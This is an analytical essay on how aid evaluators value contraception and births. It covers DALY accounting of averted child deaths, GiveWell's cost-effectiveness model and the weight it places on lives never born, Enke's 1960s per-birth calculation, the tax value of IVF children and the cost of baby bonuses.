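Measuring the result in DALYs increases the credit. Impact 2 counts 84.55 lost years for each child death, so 60 averted deaths would come to about 5,070 DALYs. A planner that minimized all DALYs would also credit the program for preventing the births of the 940 children who would have survived. If each would have lived to 80 and added the 6.6 DALYs calculated earlier, preventing their births would avert another 6,200. This part of the credit would remain even if no child died.

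Many of the averted births would only be postponed. Silverman and Kaufman cite estimates that in 65% of unplanned pregnancies in India and 52% in Jordan, the woman wanted a child, but later. Most models nevertheless treat every averted birth as one that never happens. If 600 of the 1,000 births happened later, each with a 5% risk of the child dying, there would be 30 fewer child deaths rather than 60, and 370 fewer surviving children rather than 940.

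### How investment cases report child deaths

*Returns on Investment in the Continuum of Care* (2016), a World Bank chapter that builds on a 2014 study by Stenberg and colleagues, most clearly separates deaths averted by preventing births from other averted deaths. It compares two futures for 74 countries up to 2035, one in which coverage of 50 health measures, including contraception, stays at its 2012 level and one in which coverage rises steeply.

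Suppose a country starts with 1,000 births and 60 child deaths. A program reduces births to 800 and the death rate from 6% to 4%, so 32 children die, 28 fewer than before. Better care accounts for 16 of the 28, because 2% of the 800 children survive who would otherwise have died. The other 12 are deaths that would have occurred, at the original 6% rate, among the 200 children who were never born.

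The chapter calls the 16 "lives saved" and the 12 "deaths averted." It counts both in its health results but only lives saved in its benefit-cost calculation. The distinction matters in practice because Stenberg and colleagues attributed 53% of the child deaths prevented to family planning, according to C-Fam's *Lives Saved* (2019).

USAID's total of 15 million child lives saved includes about 5 million "child lives saved from demographic impact," meaning deaths that would not happen because fewer unintended pregnancies would occur. C-Fam calculates that averting 5 million child deaths this way would require preventing more than 80 million births, and that about 94% of those children would have survived. For Afghanistan, C-Fam uses an average death rate of 76 per 1,000. At that rate, USAID's 170,000 averted deaths correspond to about 2.2 million prevented births.

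Other reports are harder to interpret. *Scaling Up Family Planning to Reduce Maternal and Child Mortality*, a study of South Africa, reports that family planning would avert 4,500 child deaths and 300 maternal deaths in 2030. A reader cannot tell from these totals alone how many more children would be alive. Labels also change when figures are reused. Impact 2 counts deaths before age five averted by improved birth spacing, but DKT International's *DKT’s 2024 Health Impact and Sales Results Newsletter* (2025) calls them averted "infant deaths," a term that normally covers only the first year of life.

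The Guttmacher Institute used to publish estimates of infant deaths averted. *Assessing Costs and Benefits Of Sexual and Reproductive Health Interventions* (Vlassoff, Singh and colleagues, 2004) includes tables of infant deaths averted and of children who would not lose their mothers. Guttmacher's current calculator reports only maternal deaths. According to Silverman and Kaufman, most studies of contraception that use DALYs also leave out children's deaths. This avoids counting the deaths averted by preventing births while ignoring the children who would have survived, but it omits any benefit to children from better-spaced births.

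### Is an averted death a life saved?

C-Fam argues that "there is no life saved without a living survivor," and that if preventing a birth counts as saving a child from death, contraception could equally count as a cheap way to prevent Alzheimer's disease. C-Fam has a political interest in the argument, but its arithmetic is correct, and the World Bank chapter makes the same distinction between lives saved and deaths averted. MSI, which would gain from a larger figure, also leaves deaths averted by preventing births out of Impact 2.

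C-Fam goes further and wants analysts to count the would-be survivors as a loss. That requires giving new lives a positive weight, which would count equally against a couple's decision to stop at two children. Someone who is neutral about adding people can reject the credit for averting 60 deaths without counting the 940 would-be survivors as a loss.

The best moral case for counting the 60 averted deaths as a benefit relies on the asymmetry. If a child would live two years and die in pain, her life might be worse than no life, so preventing it would be a gain, while preventing the 940 good lives would be no loss. But the gain would then be the suffering she avoids, not the 84.55 years she would lose by dying, because a child who is never conceived does not get those years either.

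Defenders can reply that the figures are forecasts of caseloads. A health ministry needs to know how many sick newborns to expect, and if births fall by 1,000, it will see about 60 fewer child deaths. The Guttmacher Institute's *Adding It Up 2024* estimates that each extra dollar spent on contraception in Africa saves $2.49 on maternal, newborn and abortion care, because fewer women need that care. Accounting for births that won't happen also prevents double counting, since newborn care cannot save children who are never born. These are good reasons to include the 60 fewer deaths in a budget forecast, but not to describe them as lives saved.

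Another reply is that a woman who avoids a dangerous pregnancy exists either way, so her survival counts as a gain under nearly every rule. Euronews (2025) reports a study in *The Lancet Global Health* estimating that contraceptive use averted 77,400 maternal deaths in 2023, about a quarter of all maternal deaths averted that year. C-Fam accepts that these women are real survivors but objects that preventing pregnancies does not make pregnancy safer for women who want children. That is true, but it does not make the other women's survival less valuable.

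A planner that valued births could not decide the matter on maternal deaths alone. The British figures imply that 3,910 women survived and 1.3 million births did not happen, so the two would balance if each new life had about 1/330 the weight of a death averted. If half the births were only postponed, the break-even weight would be about 1/170, close to the 1/140 for the car-seat laws. Neither figure includes the value to women of deciding for themselves whether and when to have children.

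Contraception also spares parents the death of a child. Silverman and Kaufman note that miscarriages and stillbirths can bring psychological distress, stigma and violence from a partner, and losing a young child can be at least as painful. Analysts have good reason to count these harms because they fall on people who exist either way, but they should count them as harms to the parents. If each death harmed the family as much as losing three healthy years, averting 60 deaths would be worth 180 healthy years, compared with about 5,070 if the children's own lost years counted. An analyst who includes the parents' grief should also include the value to parents of the 940 children who would have survived. Silverman and Kaufman note that many women come to welcome a pregnancy they did not plan.

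## GiveWell's valuation of contraception

A donor choosing between contraception, mosquito nets and cash transfers needs to compare them on one scale, but contraception does more than avert deaths. GiveWell, a nonprofit that directs roughly $400 million a year to global health programs, ranks programs by the good it estimates they do per dollar. *Valuing Contraception in GiveWell's Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (GiveWell, 2025) estimates the value of a year of modern contraception and states what value GiveWell gives to the births that contraception prevents.

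### The unit of value

One *unit of value* is the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing one DALY is worth 2.3 units. Preventing a death is worth 84 units for an infant, 116 for an older child under five, and 125 for a mother, including 15 for the effects on her children.

GiveWell's best guess is that a year of modern contraception is worth 0.7 units, about as much as raising one person's income by 60% for a year. Providing eight women with contraception for 20 years would then be worth about as much as saving one young child. A year counts only if a program provides it to a woman who wants contraception and would otherwise have gone without, so this measure is stricter than the couple-year of protection.

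### From a year of contraception to 0.3 pregnancies

Most of the benefits depend on how many unintended pregnancies a year of contraception prevents. GiveWell estimated this in two ways and averaged the results.

The first way uses the Guttmacher Institute's survey-based figures for 17 countries. Women who want to avoid pregnancy but use no modern method have about 0.43 unintended pregnancies a year, and women who use one have about 0.04. GiveWell reduced the difference from 0.40 to 0.34 because women who start contraception through a program are not typical: more of them already use traditional methods such as withdrawal, they have less practice with modern ones, and about a tenth face little risk of pregnancy, mostly because they have recently given birth. GiveWell mainly doubts Guttmacher's starting figure, a 40% pregnancy rate for women using no method, which seems to be a best guess.

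The second way uses five field studies. For each one, GiveWell divided the fall in pregnancies by the rise in years of contraceptive use. It gave more weight to studies in which more women took up contraception.

| Study | Pregnancies averted per year of contraception | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matlab program, Bangladesh | 0.59 | 41% |
| Radio campaign, Burkina Faso | 0.45 | 25% |
| Counseling and free services, Malawi | 0.31 | 6% |
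| Retrospective cohort, Kenya | −0.09 | 24% |
| Vouchers, Zambia | −0.57 | 4% |

A negative figure means pregnancies rose along with contraceptive use, which probably reflects chance or differences between the groups. The weighted average is 0.33. GiveWell cut it to 0.27, mainly because of doubts about Matlab, where health workers visited married women every two weeks from 1977. The workers brought contraceptives and, later, vaccines and other care for children, so contraception may not explain the whole fall in births. Fertility in Bangladesh at the time was also about 50% higher than in low-income countries today.

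The average relies on Matlab even more than its weight suggests. Without Matlab, the other four studies average about 0.15, and combining that with the survey estimate would give about 0.24 instead of 0.30. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for the figure is 0.2 to 0.4. Across that range, the value of a year of contraception changes only from 0.6 to 0.8 units, because some of the benefits do not depend on pregnancies.

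Of the 0.30 pregnancies averted, about 0.11 would have ended in abortion and 0.04 in miscarriage. Another 0.10 would have been *mistimed* births, at least two years earlier than the mother wanted, and 0.05 would have been *unwanted* births, which she did not want at any time. GiveWell assumes that a woman who avoids a mistimed birth has a child later, so only averting unwanted births reduces the population, by about 0.8 children per woman over a lifetime of use.

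### Where the 0.7 units come from

| Benefit | Units per year of contraception |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths and illnesses among mothers | 0.09 |
| Better health of children born at a better time | 0.10 |
| Lower medical costs | 0.04 |
| Higher earnings for women | 0.05 |
| More resources for the woman's other children | 0.19 |
| Women's subjective wellbeing | 0.23 |
| Total | 0.70 |

**Health.** Like Impact 2, this model counts only the child deaths averted by better timing. GiveWell estimates that a well-timed birth lowers a child's risk of dying before age five by 11%. That comes to 0.008 deaths averted per mistimed birth avoided, compared with 0.06 in Impact 2. GiveWell made large deductions because the evidence is observational, and it used more recent death rates.

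A planner that counted only people who exist either way would again have to leave out this benefit. Together with the related medical savings, this benefit makes up about 0.12 of the 0.70 units.

**Earnings.** Studies from Bangladesh, Colombia and Indonesia suggest that each year of contraception raises a woman's income by about 0.17% for perhaps 15 years. The Bangladeshi estimate was slightly negative and statistically insignificant, and GiveWell rounded it up to zero.

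**Resources for other children.** GiveWell estimates that averting one unwanted birth gives each of the woman's other children about half a year more schooling and 2.6% more income over a 40-year career. One of the two studies behind this estimate relies on Indian parents' tendency to have more children if their first is a girl. The other compares families in Burkina Faso, some of which were physically unable to have as many children as they wanted. GiveWell reduced the estimates by 40% because of possible publication bias and doubts about both methods. A woman has about 3.4 other children who survive to adulthood, so each unwanted birth averted is worth roughly 4 units to them in total.

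The estimate for the largest benefit in the table, subjective wellbeing, is an intuitive guess. GiveWell assumes that worrying less about pregnancy and having more control over it is worth 0.1 DALYs a year, about the same as avoiding a year of mild to moderate anxiety.

GiveWell compared the total with two other kinds of evidence, one of which suggests a lower value and the other a higher one. The amounts that women in Uganda, Cameroon and Ethiopia were willing to pay imply a value of only 0.02 to 0.3 units. But some women can't afford to pay what contraception is worth to them, and some may underestimate its benefits. Two trials that measured mental health and wellbeing imply a value of 1.1 to 3.4 units.

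The trial results are hard to believe. The radio campaign in Burkina Faso raised contraceptive use by about 6 percentage points and average wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations. If all of that gain went to the women who started using contraception, they would have gained an average of about 4.6 standard deviations each, which is enormous. The women whom the campaign was most likely to influence also gained about 30% less than average, so the campaign probably improved wellbeing in ways other than increasing contraceptive use.

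GiveWell's middle range for the total is 0.3 to 1.1 units, which roughly covers the gap between the lower values from the first kind of evidence and the higher values from the second. The best guess varies by country, from 0.35 in Indonesia to 1.05 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

GiveWell turns this value into a price limit using a benchmark of about 0.00335 units per dollar, based on the extra consumption that cash transfers make possible. In April 2025 it looked for programs at least ten times as good, or 0.0335 units per dollar. A year of contraception worth 0.7 units meets that standard at a cost of up to about $21, which GiveWell rounded to $20. One study put typical costs at $30 to $60, so GiveWell expected only exceptional programs to qualify.

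### Lives that do not occur

The 0.7 units include nothing for the people who would have lived, and this choice matters most. A year of contraception averts 0.049 unwanted births, and an infant's death counts for 84 units. If each averted birth counted as much as an infant's death, the loss would be 0.049 × 84, or about 4.1 units, which is almost six times the benefits.

| Weight on new lives | Cost of missing lives | Net value of a year of contraception |
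|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.70 |
| 5% | 0.21 | +0.49 |
| 10% | 0.41 | +0.29 |
| 17% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| 100% | 4.12 | −3.42 |

GiveWell says that a weight of about 20% would make the programs harmful on balance. On its own figures, the break-even point is about 17%. It would be about 12% if the comparison were with a death later in early childhood, valued at 116 units.

These weights are far above the 1/330 calculated from the figures for British aid because GiveWell counts benefits besides mothers' survival and does not count mistimed births as missing lives. Without the other benefits, the break-even weight would be only about 1%. GiveWell acknowledges that some women who postpone a birth will never have the later child, because they change their minds or can no longer conceive. If that happened in a quarter of cases and the benefits stayed the same, the break-even weight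 would fall to about 11%.

GiveWell consulted ethicists, charities, its staff and some of its donors before settling on zero. It gives three main reasons:

- Most of the staff and donors it spoke with were comfortable with zero, and many cited respect for reproductive autonomy.
- In recent surveys in five African countries, between 20% and 50% of women and men wanted no more children.
- The World Health Organization supports family planning, as do 36 governments of low- and middle-income countries that have made formal commitments to it.

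The last two reasons only weakly support a weight of exactly zero. Parents who want no more children are judging what another child would mean for their family, and may be right to stop even if the child would have a good life. Governments may likewise think that the benefits outweigh a real loss. GiveWell accepts the point about parents and says only that people do not seem to value possible children enough to override the reasons for avoiding an unwanted pregnancy.

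The argument from autonomy is stronger, but it supports a different conclusion. In the version GiveWell describes, bodily autonomy is a right that limits how anyone may pursue good outcomes, so it would be wrong to withhold contraception from women in order to enlarge the population, however valuable the extra lives might be. That explains why a government should not ban contraception. But as some of the people GiveWell consulted pointed out, a donor who spends money on malaria nets rather than contraception violates nobody's rights.

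They also objected that the missing people would have had experiences and relationships, and that many religions and ethical theories give their lives value. Some argued that uncertainty calls for a discount rather than a weight of zero. Someone who gave the total view a 20% chance of being right and neutrality an 80% chance might average the two to get a weight of 20%. This assumes that both views measure value on the same scale, which a defender of neutrality could deny.

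GiveWell says it is highly uncertain about this valuation and has not studied in depth what people in the affected countries think. Its spreadsheet lets readers enter their own weight, and GiveWell has considered offering donors a fund that excludes family planning.

The model omits some other effects of having a child. Parents often grow happier with a child they did not want at first, but GiveWell assumes that other changes in wellbeing outweigh this. Siblings may also enjoy having another brother or sister, which GiveWell has not investigated. GiveWell leaves out effects on economic growth, which could be positive or negative, because it does not count them for other programs.

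### Saving a child and averting a birth

The philosopher Hilary Greaves has argued that analysts use inconsistent rules for life-saving and family planning. When a program saves a child, they count the child's future but ignore how an extra person affects everyone else. They do the reverse when a program averts a birth, counting the advantages of having one person fewer but ignoring the future that person would have had.

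GiveWell's figures show how the argument works. The effects it leaves out are in parentheses.

| | Saving a child under five | Averting an unwanted birth |
|---|---|---|
| The child's own life | +116 | (−84 at full weight) |
| Resources for the family's other children | (about −4) | about +4 |

Counting every effect gives totals of +112 for saving a child and −80 for contraception, before contraception's other benefits. Counting only the bottom row would make saving a child look slightly harmful, which hardly anyone would accept. A planner that counts only people who exist either way gets +112 and +4.

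That third method offers the best reply to Greaves. A child with malaria already exists and has a future to lose, while a child who is never conceived does not, so treating their lives differently follows from a single rule. The only inconsistency left is the 4 units for household resources. GiveWell admits that it credits contraception with freeing these resources but does not subtract anything from the value of life-saving programs for using them.

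GiveWell defends this partly with a survey in Ghana and Kenya. When asked how a death in the household affects its finances, people mentioned funeral costs and lost working time, but not having more resources for each remaining member. GiveWell recognizes that they may have been reluctant to name an advantage. It also suggests that unplanned children may strain a family more than planned ones, often because the family was already short of money, though it says it has no fully worked-out argument.

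Its most convincing defense is that the omission makes little difference to the value of saving lives. Subtracting 4 units would reduce the value of saving a child by about 3%, and a test on a malaria medicine program produced a 2% reduction. The same consideration matters much more for contraception. If the resources for other children were left out, a year of contraception would be worth 0.51 units instead of 0.70. The April 2025 price limit would fall from about $21 to $15, and the break-even weight on new lives would fall from 17% to 12%.

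Relying on people who exist either way brings back the problems with neutrality, and it doesn't quite match what GiveWell does. The 0.7 units include the better health of children born later. The "existing children" who get more schooling also include some not yet conceived, since GiveWell expects a young woman's future children to benefit too. It is more accurate to say that GiveWell counts the children a family would have in any case, whoever they turn out to be, and ignores any additional child. This handles timing sensibly but doesn't explain why the additional child counts for nothing.

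Another reply is that both programs help families get what they want, since parents want their sick child to live and a woman who seeks contraception does not want to become pregnant. However, once an unwanted child is born, GiveWell would value saving her as much as any other child. The parents' wishes therefore determine the value of a life only before it starts, and the reply still depends on the difference between existing and possible people.

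### How saving children changes later births

The comparison so far assumes that saving a child adds one person to the population, but the child's survival can also affect how many children the parents have afterwards. Parents who lose a child may have another to replace it. Breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, so a mother whose infant dies and who stops breastfeeding can conceive again sooner. Where many children die, parents may also have extra children in case some die, and they stop doing so only when they notice that survival has improved.

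Suppose that saving one child leads the parents to have *r* fewer later births, and that *w* is the weight on new lives. If a full life counts for 84 units, saving an infant is worth

84 × (1 − *r* × *w*)

The last row of the table gives the value of averting an unwanted birth, including all the benefits of contraception. Those benefits total 0.70 units for every 0.049 unwanted births averted, or about 14 units per birth averted.

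| | *w* = 0 | *w* = 20% | *w* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant saved, no effect on later births | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Infant saved, half a birth fewer | 84 | 76 | 42 |
| Infant saved, one birth fewer | 84 | 67 | 0 |
| Unwanted birth averted | 14 | −3 | −70 |

Life-saving programs thus also prevent some births, and a planner that counts missing lives against contraception must count them against these programs too. If missing lives get full weight, saving an infant whose parents would otherwise have had a replacement adds nothing beyond sparing the child's suffering and the parents' grief. If they get 20% weight, life-saving keeps at least four-fifths of its value, while contraception becomes slightly harmful.

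The parents' response also affects the 4 units for household resources. If they have one birth fewer, the family ends up the same size and the saved child takes nothing extra from the others, so GiveWell would be right not to subtract anything for those resources. If parents have half a birth fewer on average, the deduction would be about 2 units.

David Roodman reviewed the evidence on how births respond to falling child mortality for GiveWell in 2014. He concluded that births rarely fall by more than one per death averted. Where women have about two children and can control their fertility, the drop is close to one for one. Where families are large, it is smaller, so saving children there increases the population. Most of the studies compare places or periods in which mortality fell, and other changes, such as better schooling for girls, can lower both deaths and births.

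GiveWell's *Family Planning Mobile Outreach* (2026) discusses a recent trial in which Dupas and colleagues tested part of the insurance explanation. The trial covered more than 14,000 households in 499 villages in rural Burkina Faso. Giving people accurate information about child mortality had no detectable effect on births or contraceptive use. This suggests correcting parents' beliefs is not enough to change family size within three years. The trial did not test how parents respond when their own child dies or survives.

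GiveWell notes that the Matlab program's vaccines and other health care for children may have influenced parents' decisions about having another baby. If healthier children led to fewer births, some of the 0.59 pregnancies averted per year of contraception in that study were due to the children's care, and the figure overstates the effect of contraception.

### Grants and revisions since April 2025

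GiveWell had made only a couple of small grants for family planning when it published its model. In June 2025 it recommended $159,655 for contraceptive supplies in Katsina, Nigeria. By August 2026 it had made around $20 million in further grants, according to GiveWell's *Finding the Bottlenecks in Family Planning Access* (2026), as the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut their aid.

One of them gave $6.3 million to MSI Reproductive Choices in September 2025, for teams of nurses who visit remote communities in Nigeria and Sierra Leone two to four times a year. GiveWell's *MSI Reproductive Choices* (2026) shows the calculation. For Nigeria, it goes as follows:

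1. A grant of $3.31 million pays for about 490,000 years of contraception, at $6.74 each.
2. About half of those years would not have happened otherwise, which leaves 245,000.
3. At 0.86 units each, because mothers and infants face higher risks in Nigeria, they are worth 211,000 units.
4. Deductions for unwanted contraception and for money that others spend or would have spent reduce this to 152,000 units.
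5. That is 0.046 units per dollar, about 14 times the benchmark.

Across both countries, the grant should provide about 520,000 additional years of contraception and avert 160,000 unintended pregnancies. By the general model's ratios, that would avert roughly 200 mothers' deaths and 400 young children's deaths, and 26,000 people would never be born. At full weight, those missing lives would count as a loss of about 2.1 million units, against benefits of 0.4 million before deductions.

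The second step is the least certain. In interviews, 32% of clients in Nigeria and 46% in Sierra Leone knew of another provider offering the same service. GiveWell used its own judgment to estimate how many would have gone there, and its middle range for the additional share is 25% to 70%. It found no randomized trials of similar mobile teams. In the Burkina Faso trial, vouchers for free contraception had no significant effect on use compared with a 10% discount, while the program in Malawi raised use by about 6 percentage points.

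GiveWell's *UNFPA Supplies Partnership* (2026) reports that a further $10 million went in February 2026 to a United Nations fund that buys contraceptives in bulk for up to 54 countries. GiveWell expects the money to provide about 920,000 additional couple-years of protection and still values each at 0.7 units.

GiveWell lowered its funding standard from ten times the benchmark to eight in November 2025, and then to six in 2026. This raised the most it would pay for a year of contraception worth 0.7 units from $20 to $35, although its estimate of the value did not change.

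The lower standard also leaves more room for a positive weight on new lives. Suppose an additional year costs $18, close to GiveWell's estimate for mobile teams. A program worth 0.70 units per year before any deductions would have missed the old standard if the weight on new lives were above about 2%. It would meet the new standard at weights up to about 8%. Both figures are well below the 17% at which the program would become harmful, because a donor with better uses for the money should stop funding it long before its net value reaches zero.

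The weight is still zero in the August 2026 report on mobile teams. When GiveWell published the model, it gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2027 it would fund a survey asking people in the countries concerned how they compare contraception with other benefits. Results from separate randomized trials of MSI's mobile teams in northern Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are due in 2027.

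## Putting a money value on a birth

GiveWell's valuation of contraception excludes effects on economic growth. Those effects were the main economic argument for contraception in the 1960s, when Stephen Enke, an economist at the RAND research institute, calculated their value in dollars per birth.

### Enke's calculation

Enke (1966), in *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth*, treated a birth as an investment and valued preventing one at the *present value* of what the person would have consumed, minus the present value of what she would have produced. Present value is what a future sum is worth today. At a discount rate of 15% a year, $115 next year is worth $100 now, and $100 in thirty years is worth about $1.50.

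Suppose a person would consume $100 a year for 60 years and produce $160 a year from age 15. Over her life she would produce $1,200 more than she consumed. The table shows what her birth is worth to everyone else at different discount rates.

| Discount rate | Consumption before age 15 | Surplus from age 15 | Net value to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,500 | +$2,700 | +$1,200 |
| 2% | −$1,311 | +$1,341 | +$30 |
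| 5% | −$1,090 | +$539 | −$551 |
| 15% | −$672 | +$56 | −$616 |

Her life is the same in every row, but children consume before they produce, so discounting reduces the present value of what they produce more than that of what they consume. Vlassoff and colleagues found that analysts have used discount rates from 0 to 15%, a range wide enough to turn this birth from a large gain into a large loss.

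Enke used a discount rate of 15%. For a country with an income of $100 per head, he estimated that preventing a birth would release consumption worth $280 over the next fifteen years. The person's surplus between ages 15 and 55 would be about $840, but its present value at birth was only $17. He therefore valued preventing the birth at $263, or 2.6 times the average annual income.

Almost all of the $263 comes from discounting. Enke also gave the value of the released consumption at discount rates of 10% and 20%, and his three figures imply that the child would consume roughly $850 before age 15 if nothing were discounted, nearly the same as the $840 surplus. The method counts the birth of his typical person as a loss even though she would pay her way over a lifetime.

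### The five-dollar claim

Enke also compared two ways of raising output per head in a country of five million people that produces $500 million a year. One is to invest $500,000 a year in factories that return 15%. After ten years, annual output is $750,000 (0.15%) higher. The other is to spend the same money on contraception, mainly intrauterine devices, at $1 a year for each of 500,000 women. If each woman would otherwise have 0.15 births a year, the population after ten years is 750,000 (15%) smaller. Enke concluded that money spent on preventing births was 100 times as effective.

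He did not want governments to stop building dams. He thought they could usefully spend at most about a twenty-fifth as much on birth control as on conventional development projects, and that birth control depended on adults wanting fewer children.

Robert Komer, a National Security Council aide, told President Lyndon Johnson about the ratio in April 1965, before the article appeared (*Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff*). He warned that the figures came from "just one good economist" but suggested using foreign aid to encourage birth control. In a note to a colleague, he called the study "a hard dollar and cents argument."

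Johnson addressed the United Nations in San Francisco on June 25, 1965. According to Big Think, he said that less than five dollars put into population control was "worth a hundred dollars invested in economic growth." The New York Review of Books dates the remark to 1966, but Johnson (1965) recalled telling the United Nations in San Francisco about population in his August 1965 *Letter to Secretary General U Thant*. Enke's papers are the likely source of the comparison, although Enke's ratio was 100 to 1 and Johnson's was 20 to 1.

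Johnson's more cautious ratio fits the costs of a real program better. Enke's example implies a cost of under $7 per birth prevented. Livingstone's *What Do Economists Really Know About Population?* (1975) cites a 1963 estimate of $25 to $30 from Taichung, Taiwan. At that cost, Enke's ratio falls from 100 to about 24. Estimates for other programs went as high as $7,000 per birth, because persuading people costs far more than the contraceptive devices do.

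Even if the costs are right, the claim holds only for income per head over a short period. The comparison ends after ten years, when none of the 750,000 missing people would have been old enough to work.

American policy was moving in the same direction for other reasons too, including food shortages abroad. The US aid agency started its first population program in 1965, according to PAI's *The State of the Union Address That Kickstarted International Family Planning Programs*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in 1967 a group of senators backed $50 million a year for voluntary family planning overseas.

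### Whose consumption counts

The economist Harvey Leibenstein objected that Enke had ignored the value of children to their parents. Suppose a farming family of four lives entirely on its own produce, worth $400 a year. With a third child, each member gets $80 instead of $100. If the parents prefer the child to the extra food, they gain and nobody outside the family loses, yet Enke's method counts everything the child eats as a loss. Enke later accepted that he should have included this value. Livingstone notes that the omission matters least when a program only helps couples avoid births they don't want.

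Julian Simon, another economist, pointed out that a government that took the method seriously would probably find that income per head over the next fifteen years would be highest if nobody had babies. Disaster would come later, as the workforce shrank toward zero.

Livingstone himself questioned the 15% rate. It makes sense if a country can invest the money it saves on children at a 15% return. But a poor country may have only a limited number of projects with that return, and once those are funded, the return might drop to 3%. At 3%, the loss from the birth in the first table falls from $616 to about $257.

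None of these corrections accounts for the person who is never born. Enke's stated aim was to increase the output available to people alive today. A meal counts as a benefit when one of them eats it, but only as a cost to the others when a new child does. Leibenstein compared this to a farmer deciding how many cows to keep.

A planner could instead give the new person's consumption some weight. At a discount rate of 5%, the birth in the first table breaks even when her consumption counts for 28% as much as other people's, and at 15%, when it counts for 80% as much. At full weight, her consumption cancels out because she gains exactly what others give up. That leaves her output, which is positive at any discount rate. Even then, the calculation counts only consumption as a benefit to her, and gives no value to her friendships or to being alive.

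Maximizing income per head leaves her out in a different way, because it applies the average view to income. A new family that lives well on unused land counts as a loss if its income is below average, even though nobody else is affected.

### The demographic dividend

Later economists kept the idea that fewer children leave more for everyone else, but they studied whole economies instead of single births. The *demographic dividend* is the rise in income per head that can follow a fall in births, while the share of people of working age is unusually high. Suppose a population of 100 includes 50 workers who produce $200 each, so income per head is $100. With 15 fewer children, the same total output is divided among 85 people, and income per head is about $118. The gain lasts only if the country invests it in something durable, such as schooling or machinery, because the smaller generation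 will later have to support its retired parents.

The best-known evidence comes from East Asia, where David Bloom and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1998 that changes in age structure explained up to a third of the growth in income per head between 1965 and 1990. But Simon cited comparisons of poor countries that found no correlation between population growth and income growth. Such comparisons can't settle how population growth affects income, because rising incomes also lead people to have fewer children. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz and his colleagues credit education with most of the apparent dividend, because it both raises incomes and lowers births.

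Quamrul Ashraf, David Weil and Joshua Wilde avoided the problem of separating cause from effect by building a simulation from separate estimates of each mechanism by which fertility affects income. In their simulation, if Nigeria's fertility followed the United Nations' low projection instead of its medium one, a difference of about half a child per woman, income per head would be 5.6% higher after 20 years and 11.9% higher after 50. The 50-year gain amounts to only about 0.2% a year.

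In 2012 the demographer Hans-Peter Kohler produced much larger estimates for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks development spending by its benefits per dollar. He estimated that each dollar spent on family planning produced $90 to $150 in benefits, with $30 to $50 coming from fewer deaths of infants and mothers and $60 to $100 from faster growth in income per head. About two-thirds of the benefit therefore depends on income per head, the measure Enke used, and the ratio does not include any value for the lives of people who are not born.

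Averages can also rise because children who would have lowered them are never born. In *Does Parents' Access to Family Planning Increase Children's Opportunities?*, Bailey, Malkova and McLaren (2017) estimated the effects of family planning programs that US counties introduced at different times between 1964 and 1973. Children born after a program began lived in households with 2.8% higher incomes and were 7% less likely to be poor. About two-thirds of the gain came from higher incomes among parents, and the rest from a change in which families had children.

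If eight children live in households with incomes of $50,000 and two in households with incomes of $20,000, the average is $44,000. If one of the poorer children is never born, the average rises to about $46,700, although no child is better off. Higher incomes for the same parents are a benefit on almost any view, so an evaluation should report them separately from changes in the average caused by who is born.

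### The tax value of an IVF child

The same kind of calculation makes births look profitable under different assumptions. Connolly, Panda and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the government public economic benefits*, asked whether the South African government would recover the cost of paying for IVF. They estimated the taxes an average child would pay up to age 70, subtracted what the government would spend on the child, and adjusted for survival, unemployment and informal work. They discounted all amounts at 5% a year.

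| Item, per child | Present value in rand |
|---|---|
| Income taxes | 452,869 |
| Taxes on spending | 494,521 |
| Education | −182,726 |
| Health care | −148,475 |
| Social grants | −181,963 |
| Net tax | 434,225 |

(The items don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

An IVF cycle at a public clinic cost about 11,300 rand and led to a birth 14.7% of the time, so each birth cost about 77,000 rand. Dividing the net tax by this cost gives a return of 5.64 rand for every rand spent.

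The result depends on the discount rate almost as much as Enke's did. The return is 9.54 at a 4% discount rate and 1.53 at 7%. If the trend continued, the government would lose money at 8%.

Connolly and colleagues also assumed that wages would grow by 7.17% a year, faster than their 5% discount rate, so a wage forty years into a career has more than twice the present value of the starting wage. With Enke's 15% discount rate and no wage growth, the later wage has less than 1% of the starting wage's present value. The growth rate comes from tax records for 2007 to 2016, when South African inflation averaged about 6%, so most of the growth appears to be inflation. If the 5% discount rate is meant for inflation-adjusted amounts, as is usual in health economics, the study greatly overstates the return.

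The costs are also incomplete, because they cover schools, health care and grants but not police, courts or roads, which a larger population also needs. Connolly works for a consultancy as well as a university, and his method could support a case for public funding of almost any fertility treatment.

Only the treatment cost in the calculation is specific to IVF, so the same reasoning implies that each birth South Africa's free contraception permanently prevents costs the treasury 434,225 rand.

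Like Enke's method, the tax calculation measures what a person is worth to others. If a child will be too disabled to work, the net tax is negative, however much she enjoys her life. A cut in old-age pensions would raise the value of every birth, because the government would pay each person less.

### What a baby bonus costs per birth

Governments that want more births often pay parents to have children. Australia introduced a universal baby bonus of A$3,000 in 2004, raised it to A$5,000 by 2008 and abolished it in 2014. Evaluators usually report the *cost per added birth*, which is the program's total cost divided by the number of births that would not have happened without it.

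Most of the money spent on a baby bonus goes to parents who would have had the child anyway. If a A$3,000 bonus raises births from 100 to 103, the government pays for all 103, so each additional birth costs A$103,000. If the bonus raises births by 10%, each additional birth costs A$33,000.

The hard part is estimating the increase. Australian fertility rose after 2001 along with the payments, but Chen, Lloyd and Yip (2018), in *A new method of identifying target groups for pronatalist policy*, point out that it also rose in countries that paid no bonus. In Australia, a growing number of women had reached their later childbearing years with few or no children, and such women are more likely to give birth. Better studies therefore compare families or periods that differ mainly in the payment:

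- **Quebec.** From 1988 to 1997 the province paid up to C$8,000 for a third or later child, and much less for first and second children. Kevin Milligan compared families of different sizes in Quebec and the rest of Canada. He estimated that births rose by about 12% overall and by 25% among families eligible for the full amount, at a cost of roughly C$15,000 per added birth.
- **Spain.** The government introduced a payment of €2,500 per birth in 2007 and cancelled it in 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová used the timing of both changes and found a 3% rise in births after the introduction and a 6% fall after the cancellation. These effects imply a cost of about €86,000 or €42,000 per added birth.
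- **Australia.** Robert Drago and colleagues used a household survey to estimate a cost of at least A$126,000 per added birth. The design is weaker, because every family became eligible at the same time.

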